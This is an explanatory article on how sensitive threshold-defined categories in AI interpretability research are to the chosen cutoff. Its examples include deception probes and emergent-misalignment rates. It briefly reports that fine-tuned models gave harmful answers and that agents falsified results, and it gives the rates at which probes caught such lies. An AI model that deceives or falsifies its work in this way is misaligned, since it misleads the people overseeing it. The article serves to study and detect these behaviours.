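# How robust threshold-defined categories of AI behaviour are to the choice of threshold

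## What a threshold-defined category is, and what it means for one to be robust

A threshold-defined category is the set of items whose numerical score lies above, or sometimes below, a value that researchers choose, called the threshold. Researchers define many categories in the study of AI systems this way, including "language neurons", "retrieval heads", "deceptive responses" and "misaligned models". A slightly different threshold would often have been just as defensible, so it matters whether the findings would still have held with it.

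A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) to predict some property, such as deception. If a probe's scores for 10,000 responses follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.0 puts about 228 responses in the category "deceptive", and a threshold of 2.2 puts about 139 there. The category loses 89 members, or 39%, though the responses and the probe are unchanged. The loss is this large because normally distributed scores thin out quickly so far from the mean. Two people may therefore report different rates of deception, 2.3% and 1.4%, from the same data.

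### Scores and the items they classify

Some scores describe parts of a model. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which let the model use information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network of neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one intermediate dimension of the feed-forward network and count it as having fired when its activation is positive, so even this basic notion has a threshold, at zero. Because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, researchers also train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and its activation, like a neuron's, can serve as a score.

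Attribution scores estimate how much a component's response to the input mattered for the output, which its activation alone doesn't show. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, computed these scores for neurons on 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. They took pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and recorded each neuron's activation on both. They multiplied the difference in activation by a gradient, the rate at which the model's preference for one answer over the other changes with that neuron's activation. The product approximates how much that preference would change if the neuron's activation on one problem were replaced with its activation on the other. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

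Probe outputs usually classify pieces of text. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, some on raw activations and some on latents. A projection is a simpler score that measures how far a set of activations extends along one chosen direction. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the direction corresponds to a model's default assistant persona, and the researchers raised any projection below a threshold to that threshold. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of observed projections as thresholds and chose the 25th, which gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful behaviour and preserving capabilities.

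The item can also be a whole task run by an AI agent, or a whole model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code and measured how much this increased the activation of one latent, which they named "toxic persona". Among the models they examined, the increase separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. The label "misaligned" also depends on a threshold, because another model grades responses to 44 prompts and a cutoff on the grade determines which responses count as misaligned. The two scores diverge when little of the training data is bad. With 5% incorrect data, the latent was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Whether such a model counts as misaligned therefore depends on the choice of score as well as the threshold.

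### Absolute values, quantiles, rank cuts and learned thresholds

Researchers set thresholds in four main ways, which differ in what they hold fixed when the data change.

| Kind of threshold | Example | Fixed on new data | Free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | scores above 2.0 | the score an item needs | the size of the category |
| Quantile | the top 0.1% of scores | the category's share of all items | the score an item needs |
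| Rank cut | the *k* largest scores | the number of members | the score an item needs, and the category's share |
| Learned in training | one value per latent, fitted along with the network | the value, once training has ended | the size of the category |

Suppose a second model also produces 10,000 responses, and its scores are all 0.5 higher. The absolute threshold of 2.0 now puts about 668 responses in the category instead of 228. A quantile threshold that keeps the top 2.28% still puts 228 there, because the cutoff rises to 2.5. If the second model is more deceptive, the quantile count won't show it. But if the probe just gives higher scores to this model's style of writing, the absolute count rises without any increase in deception.

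Research on retrieval heads uses both kinds of threshold. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to reproduce it. They scored each attention head by the share of the sentence's tokens that it copied. A head counted as copying a token if its strongest attention fell on that token as the model produced it. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score over about 600 tests per model was above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold. Because the threshold is absolute, that share is an empirical result and could have been 1% or 30%. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which uses a different score, retrieval heads are by default the top 5% of heads, so the share would be 5% even in a model that could not retrieve anything.

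Two papers can also use the same name and the same kind of threshold but set it at different values. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) attributes its definition to Wu and colleagues but sets the threshold at 0.01. It counts 203 retrieval heads among the 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B and 183 among the 1,024 of Llama-3.1-8B. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) keeps the original threshold of 0.1 and finds 59 and 47 in models of the same families and sizes. The comparison is loose, because Patel and colleagues pooled heads from five languages and Bayram used a simplified score, but for any given score a lower threshold can only add heads.

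An absolute threshold also may not mark the same boundary in another model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares a larger autoencoder with a smaller one and calls a latent in the larger one novel if its direction is not similar to any direction in the smaller one. The threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means the same direction. For Gemma, adding latents below 0.4 to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, and adding the others hurt it.

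Some definitions combine several thresholds. A common method for finding language neurons, from Tang and colleagues (2024), measures how often a neuron's activation exceeds zero on text in each language. It then computes the entropy of these frequencies, which is low for a neuron that fires mostly in one or two languages. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the original method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after a filter at the 95th percentile removes negligible activity. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies the final cut from 1% to 5%. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) also includes a variant that drops the entropy step and replaces the zero threshold with a percentile of the activations, and the term "language-specific neuron" covers the sets selected by all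 of these methods.

Sparse autoencoders often use rank cuts or learned thresholds to decide which latents count as active. TopK keeps the *k* most active latents on each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests all three under added noise. TopK and BatchTopK kept the number of active latents fixed by construction. JumpReLU was trained with a penalty for missing a target of 256 active latents, but the number fell to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings and exceeded the target by 30% at another.

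A rank cut can be turned into an absolute one. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) uses a constant threshold at which the expected number of active latents is *k*, so individual tokens can have more or fewer. The share of variance the autoencoders explained barely changed, with the largest change being from 0.858 to 0.851.

### Error rates and overlap

If the true labels are known, we can count a threshold's mistakes. Suppose a careful reading of the first model's 10,000 responses shows that 100 are deceptive, and 60 of those score above 2.0. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of true members that score above the threshold, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The other 168 responses above the threshold are among the 9,900 honest ones. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of true non-members that score above the threshold, is 168 out of 9,900, or 1.7%. Despite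 the low FPR, only 26% of the responses in the category are deceptive, because there are far more honest responses than deceptive ones overall.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses no threshold. It is the probability that a random true member of the category scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to perfect separation. For example, three deceptive responses might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive response scores higher in 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the 12 deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

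*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its primary measure, alongside the TPR at a default probability threshold of 0.5, and leaves strict limits on false alarms to future work. That suits its question of whether a model's activations separate lies from truthful statements. But a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold allows few false alarms, which matters to someone who has to act on its results. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for an FPR of 2% on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the task runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), across eight models with hidden goals, the probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on lies about those goals but caught a median of 40% of them at an FPR of 2%.

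Jaccard overlap, which needs no true labels, compares two sets by dividing the number of items they share by the number in at least one of them. In the toy case, 228 responses are above 2.0 and 139 of those are also above 2.2, so the overlap is 139/228, or 0.61. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) applies the measure to a benchmark for vision-language models, in which three thresholds together select a set of 14,285 items. Moving one threshold by up to 5% in either direction gave sets of 4,967 to 16,786 items, and the overlap with the original set fell as low as 0.35. When another threshold was moved by the same amounts, the overlap stayed at or above 0.92.

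### What can be robust

The claim that a category is robust is incomplete until we specify what stays the same when the threshold changes. This may be the category's membership, its size, a comparison between groups, or the scientific or practical conclusion.

Membership is the most demanding of these. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), a rule with five thresholds sorts 168 units of language models into types. Moving any one of four thresholds by 20% changed the type of at most 3 units. Moving the fifth, which determines whether a unit counts as universal, changed 36, or 21%. Stable membership guarantees stable size, but a category's size can stay the same while its members change. Bayram took equal numbers of the top-ranked heads in Qwen2.5-7B on two different retrieval scores and compared the two sets. Their Jaccard overlap was 0.22, so only about a third of either set appears in the other.

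Changing the threshold can change which responses are in a category, and how many, without changing how two models compare. In the toy case, the first model has 228 responses above 2.0 and the second has 668. Above 2.2, the first has 139 and the second about 446. The second model has roughly three times as many at either threshold, so someone choosing the less deceptive model would choose the first either way. A rule that requires an investigation whenever a model has more than 200 responses above the threshold is less robust, because it applies to the first model at 2.0 but not at 2.2.

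Bayram's main comparison, between the query weights of retrieval heads and those of other heads, has this kind of robustness. Query weights form a head's queries, the part that determines what it attends to. Retrieval heads have smaller query weights than other heads in Qwen2.5-7B and larger ones in OLMo-2-7B. Both differences kept their sign and statistical significance as the threshold moved from 0.05 to 0.3. The difference stayed between 0.47 and 0.56 standard deviations in Qwen but ranged from 0.22 to 0.55 in OLMo, so only its direction is robust in OLMo. The signs also stayed the same when one retrieval score was replaced with the other, despite the overlap of 0.22 in Qwen. Shuffling the labels among heads of the same layer almost never produced so large a difference in Qwen, which suggests that not just any set of heads would give the same result there.

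Han and colleagues reported that tasks which rely on the same brain network in people share more neurons in language models than other tasks do. When they selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, the average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% for tasks that share a network and 3.0% for other tasks. They also tried the top 0.05%, 1% and 5%. Only 1% of the neurons selected for a task at the 5% threshold are also selected at 0.05%. The overlap was significantly higher for tasks that share a network at every threshold (p < 0.0001), but the ratio of the two overlaps fell from 5.4 at the strictest threshold to 1.4 at the loosest. When they disabled the selected neurons in one of the models, tasks in the same domain were harmed 12.9 times as much as tasks in other domains at the strictest threshold, and 2.6 times as much at the loosest.

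Han and colleagues say the decline comes mainly from weakly attributed neurons that many tasks share, and add that large sets from a finite pool must overlap more in any case. The second effect looks small here, as two random 5% samples from one pool would overlap by about 2.6%, far below the 10.2% they measured between domains. Tasks of the same domain share more neurons than tasks of different domains at every threshold tested, but they share more than four times as many only at the two strictest.

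## Examining the distribution of scores before choosing a threshold

When a category's threshold rises, the number of members it loses depends on how many items score just above the threshold and how many score far above it. A plot of the scores shows both, so it makes sense to draw one before choosing a threshold.

### How quickly a category loses members

Let S(t) be the share of items that score above t. Let f(t) be the density of scores at t, meaning the share of items per unit of score around that value. When the threshold rises from t by a small amount d, the items between t and t + d leave the category. They make up about f(t) × d of all items, and so a fraction f(t) × d / S(t) of the members. The proportional loss per unit rise in the threshold is therefore

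h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Statisticians call this the hazard rate. The name comes from survival studies, where S(t) is the share of people still alive at age t and h(t) is the death rate among them. For a larger rise in the threshold, from t₁ to t₂, the category loses a fraction 1 − S(t₂)/S(t₁) of its members.

If the scores of 100,000 items follow a standard normal distribution, about 135 items score above 3.0 and 48 above 3.3. Raising the threshold from 3.0 to 3.3 therefore removes 64% of the category's members. If instead 95,000 of the items come from that distribution and the other 5,000 come from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, about 5,121 items score above 3.0 and 5,029 above 3.3, so the same increase removes 2%.

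The two categories lose almost the same number of items, 87 and 93. The density at 3.0 is identical in the two cases because 3.0 is equally far from both means. But the hazard rate is 3.28 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, because far more items score well above the threshold in the second. A histogram would look nearly empty around 3.0 in both cases, so an empty-looking stretch doesn't make a threshold robust unless many items also score above it.

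A gap in the distribution makes a category robust only to threshold changes within the gap. In the mixture of two groups, raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.3 removes 16% of the category's members, because that range still includes part of the larger group. Raising it from 5.5 to 5.8 also removes 16%, because that range includes part of the smaller group.

If there is no gap in the scores, the share of members lost when the threshold rises depends on how fast the tail of the distribution thins out. The table shows this share for a rise of 0.3 from three starting points.

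| Distribution of scores | 1.0 to 1.3 | 2.0 to 2.3 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 39% | 53% | 64% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Power law, S(t) = 1/t² | 41% | 24% | 17% |
| Two normals, 95% at mean 0 and 5% at mean 6 | 29% | 16% | 2% |

A stricter threshold gives a less stable category when scores follow a normal distribution, but a more stable one when they follow a power law, where a few items have very large scores. This happens even though a power law has no gap. Someone who plans to keep only the most extreme items therefore needs to know the shape of the tail as well as whether there is a second group.

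These losses apply to absolute thresholds. A quantile threshold fixes the size of the category, so changing the quantile changes the membership even when the scores have a gap. The top 5% of items in the mixture score above about 3.45, which is inside the gap, and nearly all of them belong to the smaller group. Keeping the top 6% instead lowers the cutoff to about 2.3 and adds 1,000 items, almost all from the larger group. A large shift in the cutoff after a small change in the quantile is a sign of a gap.

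### Looking for a gap

A histogram is the simplest check, but wide bars can hide a narrow gap and narrow bars can create several false ones, so it helps to try more than one width. A small group is also easy to overlook. In the mixture above, the larger group's peak is 19 times as high as the smaller group's, and plotting the counts on a logarithmic scale makes the smaller peak much easier to see.

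The dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the data's cumulative curve and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. Researchers compare it with the dips that arise by chance in samples from a uniform distribution. The test is poor at detecting rare groups, because the dip can't exceed the smaller group's share of the items. A group that makes up 1% of the items gives a dip of at most 0.01, and in a sample of 100 items chance alone usually produces a larger dip. The test also misses groups that overlap, since two groups of equal size and equal spread produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

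Mixture models can find overlapping groups. The analyst fits one normal distribution to the scores, then a sum of two, then a sum of three, and compares the fits with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The method's weakness is that it assumes each group's scores are normally distributed. A sum of two normals usually fits a single skewed distribution, such as that of incomes, better than one normal does, so a better fit with two components doesn't show that there are two kinds of item. The analyst should also fit a single skewed distribution and check whether two normals still fit better.

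Psychologists have long disputed whether people with a given diagnosis form a distinct group or are only the high end of a continuum. Paul Meehl and his co-workers developed taxometric methods to decide between the two. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* defines a taxon as a category with distinct boundaries. Where there is no taxon, a diagnosis needs a threshold set by convention. Taxometric methods are used to analyse how several measurements of each person, called indicators, vary together.

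One method for testing whether people fall into two groups or along a continuum, MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut), sorts them by one indicator and tries every possible cut. At each cut, it subtracts the average of a second indicator among the people below from the average among those above. If there are two groups, this difference peaks near the cut that separates them best, whereas a continuum produces no such peak in the middle. Another method, MAXCOV, divides people into slices by one indicator and measures how strongly two others vary together within each slice. Those two are nearly unrelated within either group, so they vary together most strongly in the slices that mix the groups. A researcher with several probes for deception could apply the same methods to a model's responses.

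For decades, researchers mostly judged these curves by eye, but since 2007 they have increasingly used simulations. They generate one dataset with two groups and another with a continuum, both matched to the real sample, and run the same procedure on all three. An index then compares how well the two simulations fit the real data, with 0.5 meaning they fit equally well. Values above 0.55 support two groups, values below 0.45 support a continuum, and values in between are ambiguous. Because the simulated data match the real sample, a skewed indicator affects all three curves, so analysts are less likely to mistake the skew for a rare group.

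*Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* is a typical application. The possible taxon contained 313 adolescents, 8.1% of the sample. Three procedures gave index values of 0.320, 0.355 and 0.289, with a combined value of 0.316. These results suggest that a threshold for labelling some adolescents "callous" divides a continuum.

Most diagnoses that psychologists have tested look continuous. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, collected 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. Of these, 240 favoured a continuum, 53 favoured a taxon and 24 were ambiguous. The findings covered 17 subject areas, none of which clearly favoured taxa overall. Mental disorders were not significantly more likely to be taxa than ordinary differences in personality. This classification of findings also depends on thresholds, but it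 is robust to where they are set. A single cut anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55 labels 53 to 77 of the findings as taxa, or 17% to 24%.

Haslam and colleagues also examined 185 findings from the older method, which did not use the index. Of these, 57.8% reported a taxon, compared with 16.7% of the findings that used the index, and the difference remained after they controlled for subject area. They conclude that many of the early taxa were spurious. They name six plausible candidates, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder, but most of these have been independently replicated only once. The evidence for autism is still thin. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, describe the use of taxometric analysis on neurodevelopmental conditions as limited.

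The newer studies may miss rare taxa, because a small sample contains too few members to detect, but Haslam and colleagues found no sign that small samples explain the overall result. Larger samples gave slightly lower index values, although the difference was not significant. For mental disorders, the average index was 0.410 in community samples and 0.401 in clinical samples, where the disorders are much more common. If studies were missing taxa because of their rarity, the clinical samples should have shown more of them. Some samples are still too small to test at all, and *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a study of children with autism or ADHD, left its replication sample out of the taxometric analysis for this reason.

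A sample can also contain a gap that the population lacks. If researchers combine clinic patients with university students, the scores may form two groups only because the sample leaves out most of the people in between. Haslam and colleagues checked for mixed samples of this kind and found no significant effect on the index. The problem may be worse for AI models, because researchers often write the test cases themselves. If half the prompts tell a model to lie and the other half tell it to be honest, a deception probe may give two well-separated peaks, and a threshold between them will look very robust. Ordinary conversations contain half-truths and omissions that could fill the gap. Microbiologists similarly dispute whether an apparent gap between bacterial species is a result of sampling.

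The scale of the score can also produce two peaks. Many probes compute a number that can take any value and convert it into a probability between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function. Suppose the original numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. After the conversion, 58% of the items have probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the histogram has a peak at each end. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 removes 15% of the category's members, even though both values lie in the wide, sparsely filled valley between the peaks. On the original scale, this is a move from −0.4 to 0.4, only a fifth of a standard deviation. The conversion makes the move look larger but doesn't change which items are in the category at corresponding thresholds. A histogram of the original numbers would show a single peak, with both thresholds near its centre.

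### A gap that came from the measuring tool

The problem is more serious when the method that computes the scores pushes them apart. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this in a category of latents that researchers had used to study what chat training adds to a language model. Developers make a chat model by taking a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and training it further to answer users.

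A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. On each input, a latent has a single activation that applies to both. It also has two decoder vectors, one for each model. Multiplying the activation by a model's decoder vector gives the latent's contribution to the reconstruction of that model's activations. If only the chat model uses a concept, the latent for that concept should have a base vector with a length (norm) close to zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the crosscoder in 2024, therefore compared the two lengths. With B for the length of the base vector and C for the length of the chat vector, the score is

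relative norm = ½ × (1 + (C − B) / max(C, B))

The score is 0 if the chat vector has zero length, 0.5 if the chat and base vectors are equally long, and 1 if the base vector has zero length. Minder and colleagues call latents scoring from 0 to 0.1 base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those from 0.9 to 1.0 chat-only. At 0.9, the base vector is one fifth as long as the chat vector, and at 0.6 it is four fifths as long.

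Researchers trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The histogram of the relative norm had three clear peaks, with 1,437 latents in the base-only band, 53,569 in the shared band and 3,176 in the chat-only band. The training method can produce these peaks even when the two models share the concepts, so the peaks alone don't justify using a threshold to classify the latents.

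Like Lindsey and colleagues, Minder and colleagues trained the crosscoder with an L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents low. For each latent, the penalty is proportional to its activation multiplied by the sum of its two vector lengths, B + C. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty can create false chat-only latents.

The first, which they call complete shrinkage, occurs when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. As a simplified example, suppose a latent's true contributions have size 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its activation is 1, and training minimises half the squared error plus 0.35 for each unit of vector length. The best chat vector then has length 1.0 − 0.35 = 0.65. The same calculation for the base vector gives 0.3 − 0.35, which is negative, so its length becomes exactly zero. The true relative norm is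 0.85, outside the chat-only band, but the measured one is 1.0. In this example, the penalty acts as another threshold during training, because any base contribution below 0.35 is set to zero and the latent moves to the end of the scale.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose a shared latent has activation 1 and a vector of length 1 for each model, giving a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder could instead use two latents with activation 1, one with a vector only for the base model and one with a vector only for the chat model. The reconstruction is the same and the penalty is still (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2, so training does not favour the shared latent. But the histogram now has one item in each outer peak instead of one in the middle peak. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose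 vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). Some of these pairs were active in quite different contexts, which suggests that the models sometimes encode a concept in the same way but use it on different inputs.

Latent scaling is a method developed to test how common the artefacts were. It finds the multiple, β, of a latent's chat vector that best fits the base model's activations on the inputs where the latent is active. It then does the same for the chat model and divides the base model's β by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the concept is largely absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both.

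This ratio has two versions. The error ratio uses the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where the concept should appear if complete shrinkage has occurred. The reconstruction ratio uses the part that it did reconstruct, where the concept should appear if other base latents have taken it over. Many of the 3,176 chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios that overlapped with those of a sample of shared latents. The error ratios reached about 0.5.

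This test needs thresholds too. In their main analysis, Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5 and its error ratio below 0.2. They also varied a single threshold applied to both ratios. For comparison, they trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty. It had only 134 latents in the chat-only band, so they took its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm to match the size of the first crosscoder's set.

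| Upper limit on both ratios | L1 latents that pass | BatchTopK latents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

The last BatchTopK count is larger than the 3,176 latents in the comparison, so it must contain an error or refer to a larger set. BatchTopK gives more chat-specific latents at all three of the other limits, so the direction of the comparison is robust, but its advantage falls from 23 times as many to about twice as many. The share of L1 latents that are false also depends heavily on the limit, with about two thirds failing at 0.6 but only 6% at 0.8. However, a limit of 0.8 is very lenient, since it accepts concepts almost as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

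BatchTopK largely avoids both artefacts. It doesn't penalise vector length, so it doesn't push weak base vectors to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, and one shared latent uses less of that limit than two separate ones. Only one of its 134 chat-only latents had a ratio above 0.6, compared with 2,132 of 3,176 for L1.

The pattern held in four other pairs of models, including some in which developers had further trained a chat or reasoning model on medical text or reasoning problems. With L1, between 49.5% and 98.3% of the latents in the equivalent category were false by this measure. With BatchTopK, the share was 13.4% and 11.8% in the two Llama pairs. BatchTopK put no latents in the category in the medical and reasoning pairs, so its false rate of zero there is not very informative.

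Latent scaling comes from the same researchers who doubted the category, so a check that doesn't depend on it is useful. They took the base model's activations, added the chat-model contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence, which is how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the real chat model. If the chosen latents carry what chat training added, adding them should lower the divergence.

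For BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm reduced the divergence by 50% over the second to tenth tokens of the response, and the half with the lowest reduced it by 6%, so relative norm does identify the important latents in that crosscoder. For L1, the half with the highest relative norm did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half almost matched the best half from BatchTopK. Using all latents reduced the divergence by 78% with either crosscoder, which suggests that both had learned about the same amount about the difference between the models, but relative norm did not reliably identify which L1 latents represented that difference.

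The experiments cover only the middle layers of small models. BatchTopK also has the opposite bias, towards latents that both models share, because it selects latents by their total contribution to both models. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is therefore chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. Later studies have still adopted BatchTopK. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders (2026)*, for example, uses it to compare models from different developers.

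Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, also use BatchTopK because of L1's problems, but report that standard crosscoders of either type miss the changes when developers train a model on a narrow topic. Such changes are rare and small, so shared latents take nearly all the available places. They therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and add a training term that rewards predicting those differences. They then examine the three latents with the most extreme relative norm and test each by adding its vector to the model's activations or subtracting it. They calculate relative norm as B / (B + C), which gives 0.17 when the base vector is one fifth as long as the chat vector. The same latent scores 0.1 on Minder and colleagues' scale, with the direction reversed to match, so a threshold copied from one formula to the other would select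 different latents.

Minder and colleagues did not report how the chat-only category changes when the threshold on the relative norm moves, but the effect can be estimated from the scores and ranks they list for individual latents. In the L1 crosscoder, a latent with a score of 0.940 ranks 2,686th out of 3,176, so raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.94 would remove about 490 latents, or 15%. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, a latent with a score of 0.939 ranks fifth out of 134, so the same change would remove about 97%. The L1 category is therefore much more stable, even though most of its members are false and nearly all of those in the BatchTopK category are genuine. The L1 penalty concentrates latents at the top of the scale, far from the threshold, while with BatchTopK a threshold of 0.9 falls within a thin tail that ends at about 0.95.

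A stricter threshold would not have improved the L1 category either. Of the L1 latents that Minder and colleagues describe in detail, four pass their test for being chat-specific, and all four score below 0.95, in the bottom fifth of the category. Minder and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to interpret, so the four are not a random sample, but their scores are consistent with the finding that the half with the highest relative norm did no better than the rest. Someone who only moved the threshold would have found the category fairly stable and had no reason to doubt it. Minder and colleagues found the problem by measuring the same latents in a second way and by training a crosscoder without the L1 penalty.

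## Moving the threshold and counting who leaves and who joins

A histogram shows how many items lie near a threshold. Researchers test whether a finding depends on those items by recomputing the category and the finding at a series of thresholds, which is called a threshold sweep.

### The procedure

A sweep has five steps.

1. Fix the range and the steps before looking at any result. The range should include the values other researchers have used, and extend to values at which the finding could plausibly fail. For a quantile threshold it makes sense to multiply at each step (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%), because equal steps would put almost all the thresholds at the loose end.
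2. Recompute the membership at every threshold.
3. Compare each membership with the original one. Count the items that leave and the items that join, and inspect some of both.
4. Recompute the result that rests on the category, by the same method each time, and record its size as well as its statistical significance.
5. Work out what chance alone would give at every threshold, for example by drawing random sets of the same size.

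The third step can change how a result is interpreted. Suppose a researcher reports that the responses a probe classifies as deceptive are unusually long. In the toy case of 10,000 responses, the 228 that score above 2.0 are on average 40 words longer than the overall mean. When the threshold drops to 1.5, the category grows to 668 responses, and the average falls to 15 words above the mean. The 440 added responses must therefore average only about 2 words above the mean, since 228 × 40 + 440 × 2 is roughly 668 × 15. Nearly all of the extra length comes from the responses above 2.0, though the 15-word average alone could be misread as a weaker effect across the whole category.

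### When memberships are nested

If a category has one threshold and the scores stay the same, every item above a strict threshold is also above a looser one. The memberships are nested. The items that two nested sets share are simply the smaller set, and the items in at least one of them are the larger set, so

Jaccard overlap = size of the smaller set / size of the larger set

The overlap therefore gives no information beyond the two counts. With a quantile threshold, it doesn't depend on the data. Going from the top 1% to the top 2% gives an overlap of 0.5 for any set of scores, so that figure reflects only the size of the step and isn't evidence of instability.

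Jaccard overlap becomes informative when items can leave and join a category at the same time. This happens when noise changes the scores, when researchers swap one score for another, or when the category has two thresholds.

Emergent misalignment is a category defined by thresholds on two scores. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A second model, the judge, graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Both scores are external measures, because the judge sees only the text of an answer and not the activations that produced it. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues,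 2025) reproduced the effect in much smaller models with the same thresholds. Keeping the thresholds makes the rates easier to compare but doesn't test whether the rates depend on them.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are misaligned under this rule. A second team raises the maximum alignment score from 30 to 40 and the minimum coherence score from 50 to 60. If 25 answers leave because their coherence is between 50 and 60, and 25 others join because their alignment is between 30 and 40, both teams report a rate of 10%. But they share only 75 of the 125 answers that either team counts, an overlap of 0.6. Comparing the rates would not reveal this difference, and neither would moving one threshold at a time, because answers would then only leave or only join. The sweep therefore has to cover combinations of the two thresholds. Five values of each give 25 sets of answers to compare.

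The coherence threshold can also change the denominator. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 answers score above 50 for coherence, and 60 of those are misaligned. Raising the threshold to 70 leaves 400 coherent answers, of which 50 are misaligned. Ten answers have left the category and none have joined, so misalignment falls from 6% to 5% of all answers, yet it rises from 10% to 12.5% of coherent answers.

### How much two sets overlap by chance

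Chance matters most when the finding is an overlap, as in Han and colleagues' work on neurons for language and reasoning. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-32B, has about 1.77 million feed-forward neurons, so the top 0.1% for a task is 1,769 neurons. Two tasks from the same domain shared about 390 of these on average, and two tasks from different domains shared about 90.

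To find out how many neurons two unrelated tasks would share, imagine two random sets that each hold a fraction f of a common pool. They share a fraction f² of the pool on average, and together they cover 2f − f². The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore approximately

f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f)

The table sets this baseline beside the overlaps that Han and colleagues measured, averaged over the six models.

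| Neurons kept per task | Chance | Different domains | Same domain | Ratio of same to different | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 0.03% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 5.4 | 10.4 |
| top 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| top 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| top 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 1.4 | 3.9 |

The claim that tasks from the same domain share more neurons holds across the thresholds tested. The abstract's claim that tasks from different domains "recruit distinct neurons" is true only in comparison with more similar tasks. The neurons for tasks from different domains still overlap 60 times as much as expected by chance at the 0.1% threshold, and four times as much at 5%.

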